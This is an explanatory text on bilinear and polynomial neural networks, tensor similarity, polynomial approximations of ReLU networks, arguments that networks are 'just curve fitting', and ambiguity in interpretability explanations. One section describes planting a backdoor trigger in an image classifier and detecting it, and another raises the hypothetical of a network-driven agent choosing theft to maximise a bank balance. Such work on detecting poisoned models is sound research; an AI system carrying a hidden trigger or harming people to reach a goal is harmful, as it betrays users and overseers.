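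A similarity of 1 guarantees that the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. This is also true for other continuous functions with finite averages, including ReLU networks. The advantage of polynomials is that the averages can be calculated exactly from the weights, without sample inputs. If the similarity is just below 1, the functions could still differ substantially on rare inputs.

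For deeper networks, the calculation proceeds layer by layer. It first compares every first-layer output of one network with every first-layer output of the other, then uses the resulting small table to compare the next layer's outputs. This avoids storing the full tensor in memory.

This shortcut makes each layer's tensor symmetric separately, but not the tensor for the whole network. A similarity of 1 still guarantees the same function, but two networks with the same function can get a lower score. For example, one network could compute (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). These are the same polynomial, but the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ have no overlap with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0.

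### A planted backdoor and a small language model

To test the measure, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier with one bilinear layer, trained on photographs of house numbers. They added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labeled those images "9". The trained model classified 96% of images with the diamond as "9", and its test accuracy on ordinary images was 81%.

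They compared saved versions of the model from before and after this training. The table shows the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a larger number means the measure separates the groups more clearly.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the "9" output | 0.43 |
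| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but that requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected a change without this knowledge and showed that the change affected the "9" output, but it needed a version of the model from before the attack and didn't reveal the diamond.

The language test used a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no perceptrons and 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 versions saved during training, tensor similarity showed distinct stages with sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. No one knows the model's true stages of development, so this result is weaker evidence than the backdoor test.

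Averaging over normally distributed inputs can also give weight to behavior that never matters in practice. In the second-highest-number task, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. In the ninth, one of the four numbers was always −10, so many weights had no effect on the answer, and the correlation was 0.61.

### Limits on approximation and growth

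A bilinear network with a fixed number of layers L is not a universal approximator, because its degree is at most 2ᴸ however wide it is. If the number of layers can grow, networks with biases can compute every polynomial, so they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, though this can take many layers. For example, the best polynomial of a large degree n approximates |x| between −1 and 1 with a maximum error of about 0.28/n, so a network with ten layers, and therefore a degree of at most 1,024, has an error of at least about 0.0003. A ReLU network can compute |x| exactly, but it cannot compute x² exactly, which a single bilinear layer can do.

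Polynomials also grow quickly for large inputs. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, but doubling the input of a stack of six bilinear layers without biases or residual connections multiplies the output by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Normalization prevents this growth, but dividing by a vector's size is not a polynomial operation, so the exact analysis no longer covers the whole network.

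The exact method also doesn't apply to standard models. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that deployed models keep their nonlinear gates, so using bilinear layers means training a new model. The TinyLlama experiment suggests that retraining an existing model may be enough.

### Image models without activation functions

Polynomial image models have improved considerably. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) introduced MONet, whose layers use only multilinear operations. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) replaced the activation functions in a standard design with products, and the resulting models outperformed both MONet and the standard versions. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and computation in billions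 of operations per image.

| Design | Standard accuracy | Polynomial accuracy | Standard computation | Polynomial computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions, small | 83.0% | 83.9% | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| With attention, small | 83.6% | 84.3% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| With attention, medium | 84.5% | 84.9% | 8.0 | 9.3 |

The polynomial models used more computation and differed in depth and training, so products may not be the only reason for the improvement. But the polynomial models were consistently worse with activation functions added back.

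Early versions were unstable because multiplying large numbers produces even larger ones. Wang and colleagues solved this partly by multiplying each block's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, and could then train networks with up to 200 layers. They also kept LayerNorm. Their attention scales each score, adds 1, raises the result to the fourth power and divides it by the sum of these powers over all positions. The models have no activation functions, but they are not polynomials as a whole because LayerNorm and attention both involve division.

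### A gate that limits growth

Another approach is to keep an elementwise function but choose one that changes the layer's weights as little as possible. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose the gate

SQS(t) = (t − c·sign(t)) / (1 + λ|t|),

with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. Apart from a tiny jump at zero, it is close to t for small inputs and levels off at ±2 for large ones. The layer then behaves almost like a bilinear layer for small inputs but grows only linearly for large ones.

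| Gate | Digits, loss | Clothing, accuracy | Stories, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (bilinear) | 0.143 | 84.6% | 1.9065 |
| SQS | 0.083 | 86.2% | 1.9020 |
| SwiGLU | 0.073 | 86.8% | 1.9042 |

SQS beat the bilinear layer on all three measures, although the difference on stories is tiny. Abohwo and Mosen also calculated eigenvectors from the weights, ignoring the gate. The most important ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. These eigenvectors don't describe the SQS layer exactly, because it is not quadratic. The researchers didn't make the same comparison for SwiGLU, so it is unclear how much of the similarity is due to SQS.

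### Approximating ordinary networks with polynomials

We can also leave a network unchanged and look for the polynomial that fits it best. For standard normal inputs, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU is about

0.20 + 0.50t + 0.20t².

For standard normal inputs, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU explains 97% of the variance in ReLU's output, while the best affine function explains 73%. The quadratic gives 0.90 instead of 1 for an input of 1, but about 15 instead of 0 for an input of −10, so it is useful only near typical inputs.

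In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive formulas for the best polynomial approximations to whole perceptrons and gated layers with normally distributed inputs. They tested the formulas on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in its outputs, even at the end of training. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the affine approximation became much worse, while the quadratic one stayed about as good for most of that time. They conclude that the network was learning mostly quadratic features during this period.

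They also used the affine approximation to attack the original network. Removing the four most important input directions from every image reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to random guessing, although people could still read the digits. The ReLU network therefore relied on the directions found with the approximation.

The number of coefficients is a serious obstacle for larger models. A general quadratic map from 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 34 billion, far more than the layer it approximates. Even for the digit classifier, the exact quadratic formula required too much computation for realistic inputs, so Belrose and Rigg had to start with a simpler input distribution and improve the fit by training.

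*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) applies products to a model's internal vectors instead of its layers. Each feature in the autoencoder is a product of two linear functions of an internal vector x, and the autoencoder reconstructs all the products xᵢxⱼ of the vector's entries instead of x itself. These features can describe curved structures that a single direction would not capture. The method works on the vectors of ordinary models, but it doesn't explain how their layers compute those vectors.

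## Does the common form explain what a trained network does?

Because neural networks consist of linear maps, products and elementwise functions, some people conclude that they are "just" matrix multiplication or curve fitting. The argument has three steps:

1. A trained network is a composition of simple steps that we know exactly.
2. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples.
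3. The network's behavior is therefore curve fitting, and talk of reasoning or goals is out of place.

The first two steps are broadly correct, but the third does not follow from them. A function that fits a set of examples may also carry out an algorithm, and we cannot tell from the network's form or its fit to the examples whether it does.

### A careful version of the argument

In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (2024), the programmer Zack M. Davis objects to the idea that training a network is like breeding an animal that might turn on its owner. Davis recommends thinking instead about "how the model's outputs interpolate the training data".

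This way of thinking can make networks less mysterious. For example, an older method for learning games keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. The table is useless if the same state almost never occurs twice, as in many video games. Researchers replaced the table with a network, which can estimate values for new states from similar ones, and the resulting system learned to play Atari games.

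Davis does not conclude that networks are harmless or can't have goals. In the post, Davis writes, "I can't claim that a function approximator could never implement an agent", but thinks it more likely that people will deliberately build agents with networks as components. Such a system might search for the actions that a network predicts will add the most money to a bank account. If theft would add the most, the system will choose theft, even though the network's predictions are correct. In a later review of the post, Davis rejects the slogan "It's just math; math can't hurt you".

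One commenter replied that every program is "just" data in the same sense, so the description excludes nothing. The universal approximation theorem supports this objection. With enough units, networks of the common form can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, so we cannot work out which function a network has learned from the fact that it has this form.

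### An algorithm inside a ReLU network

Modular addition works like a clock, on which the numbers start again after reaching a limit P. For P = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a network with one hidden layer that performs it. Choose a whole number w between 1 and P − 1 and two random angles φ₁ and φ₂ for each neuron. For inputs a and b, the neuron computes

ReLU(cos(2πwa/P + φ₁) + cos(2πwb/P + φ₂)),

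and its weight for the possible answer c is cos(2πwc/P + φ₁ + φ₂). The first matrix simply stores the cosines, with one column for each value of a and b. If we average over many neurons with the same w, the random angles cancel and the score for c approaches

(4/(3π²))·cos(2πw(c − a − b)/P).

This score is largest when c − a − b is a multiple of P, which means that c is the correct answer. For P = 7 and w = 1, the correct answer scores about 0.135 and the next best about 0.084.

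The network is an ordinary ReLU perceptron that adds numbers by adding angles on a circle. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) constructs other ReLU perceptrons for modular addition, whose depth and width grow at most linearly with the number of binary digits.

Trained language models can contain algorithms too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" A network that searches through possible moves in a game would still be a function. We have to do experiments on a particular network's internal computation to find out whether it searches this way.

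### Fitting random labels

A perfect fit to the examples also does not determine the function's values at other inputs. For instance, x and x² agree at 0 and 1, but at ½ they equal ½ and ¼.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that image classifiers can fit even random labels. Several networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then on the same images with random labels. The table shows the results for networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

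| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can match any labels for n different inputs with d coordinates. The network uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line, n thresholds to separate them, and n output weights to set the values one after another.

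Classical learning theory guarantees similar accuracy on training and test data if the set of functions a method can choose from is limited enough. These networks can fit random labels, so that guarantee cannot explain why they do well on test data after training on true labels. But the architecture matters. Inception and the perceptrons all fit the true training labels perfectly, yet Inception was far more accurate on new images. Cropping the training images at random and penalizing large weights raised its accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

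Networks can also learn something about the images from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first sometimes helped a network learn from new images and sometimes hindered it.

### A bias toward simple functions

If many functions fit the data, something about the architecture and training must favor those that also work on new inputs. A popular explanation is that they favor simple functions.

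For linear models, we can prove that the training method helps determine which solution is found. Suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must output 5 for the input (1, 2). The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all work. Gradient descent changes the weights only along the direction of the input, so if it starts from zero, it ends at the weights (1, 2), the shortest solution.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews similar explanations for deep networks. Belkin proposes that training selects the smoothest function that fits the data. Wilson and Mingard's group describe a preference for functions that short computer programs can compute. Such a preference could explain why test error often rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows further. The larger network can represent more functions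 that fit, including simpler ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such preferences may exist, but argue that they don't explain why networks predict well. Classical theorems are about the whole set of functions a method can choose from, and the researchers know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of one chosen function to its accuracy on new data. Some newer guarantees apply to individual networks, but they are useful only if the functions that fit the data happen to be easy to compress.

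Which function counts as simplest also depends on the units we choose for the inputs. If we measure x₁ in units a tenth as large, the input (1, 2) becomes (10, 2), and gradient descent ends at weights of about (0.48, 0.10). For the new input (0, 1), which is the same in both units, the original model predicts 2 and this one predicts about 0.10. Each model has the shortest weight vector that fits the data in its own units, but the two compute different functions.

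The missing step could be an assumption about the tasks. In *Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2023) argues that all smooth functions a computer can calculate efficiently are compositions of functions with only a few variables each, a structure that suits deep networks. The claim that training finds these compositions is partly a conjecture, and it needs its own argument because a function that is easy to compute can be hard to learn. An example from the discussion of Davis's post is the exclusive-or of a few bits in a long string. A small circuit can compute it, but learning it from examples can be extremely hard if we don't know which bits matter and some labels are wrong.

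Fernández-Villaverde (2025), in *Deep Learning in Economics*, calls deep learning "just a sequence of geometric transformations" and says one can show that networks find the most regular function that fits the data. The second claim goes beyond the results for linear models, and "most regular" needs a definition that suits the task.

### What does follow from the form

The common form has some consequences that hold whatever the training data. Each pass has a fixed number of steps, so a transformer can carry out a long search only by writing out intermediate results. Without top-k routing, its output is also continuous in the input vectors, but a small change in the input can still change the output a lot, so continuity alone does not make a network reliable.

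The form also lets researchers remove or replace parts of a network and measure the effect, but these experiments need careful controls. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal identified a particular capital.

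### Knowing every weight

We can know all of a network's weights without understanding how it works. The weights let us calculate the output for any input, but researchers with full access to them have disagreed about how even tiny networks work.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard account of how a network adds two numbers, a and b, in modular arithmetic. In this account, called the Clock, the network represents the numbers as angles and adds them by multiplying sines and cosines. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use a different method, the Pizza, which represents a and b as points on a circle and adds them as vectors. The resulting vector points halfway between the two and is longer when they are close together, so the network's confidence depends on the difference between a and b.

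Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the original trained models and found the same disc-shaped representation in a Clock and a Pizza. They concluded that both architectures use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally.

Zhong's measure is higher the less the correct answer's score depends on the difference between a and b. A high value doesn't prove that a network is a Clock, because the ReLU network described above would also get one without computing the Clock's products. Its independent random angles remove the dependence. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) get 0.976 to 0.990, compared with 0.85 for Zhong's Clock and 0.17 for the Pizza. They seem to contradict the point above, but these values are not enough to show that they do.

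Researchers also gave competing explanations of networks that combine permutations. One explanation used matrix representations of the permutations, while *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explained the same kind of network using cosets, which are special subsets of permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed.

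Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For permutations of five objects, running a network on all 120² = 14,400 possible inputs gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a good explanation should make the proof faster. Theirs made it three times faster and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone. Their own explanation may also be incomplete for the other 55% of networks.

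### Several explanations for one network

Sometimes the evidence supports several explanations equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a network with three hidden units, ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x, and the output

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x.

For inputs between 0 and 1, the first unit and the third unit each reproduce the output on their own, so both explanations fit perfectly. Negative inputs rule out the first explanation, because the first unit outputs 0 for them.

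In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all such explanations in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons, with perfect matches for both.

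The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so the totals include redundant copies as well as different algorithms.

Circuits found in language models are similarly ambiguous. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs, so the researchers conclude that they perform the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied the analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. So we can't assume that different circuits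 describe the same mechanism.

Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For 28 of 32 questions across three models, setting 12 neurons to their values from the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France, to the final one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For 17 of the 28 questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

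Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that lets researchers reliably predict or change a model's answer may be enough for that purpose. To claim that it is "the" mechanism, they also have to rule out the alternatives, for example by testing a wider range of inputs or changing several parts at once. Choosing the smallest circuit does not always narrow the explanations to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two smallest explanations, so neither is simpler.
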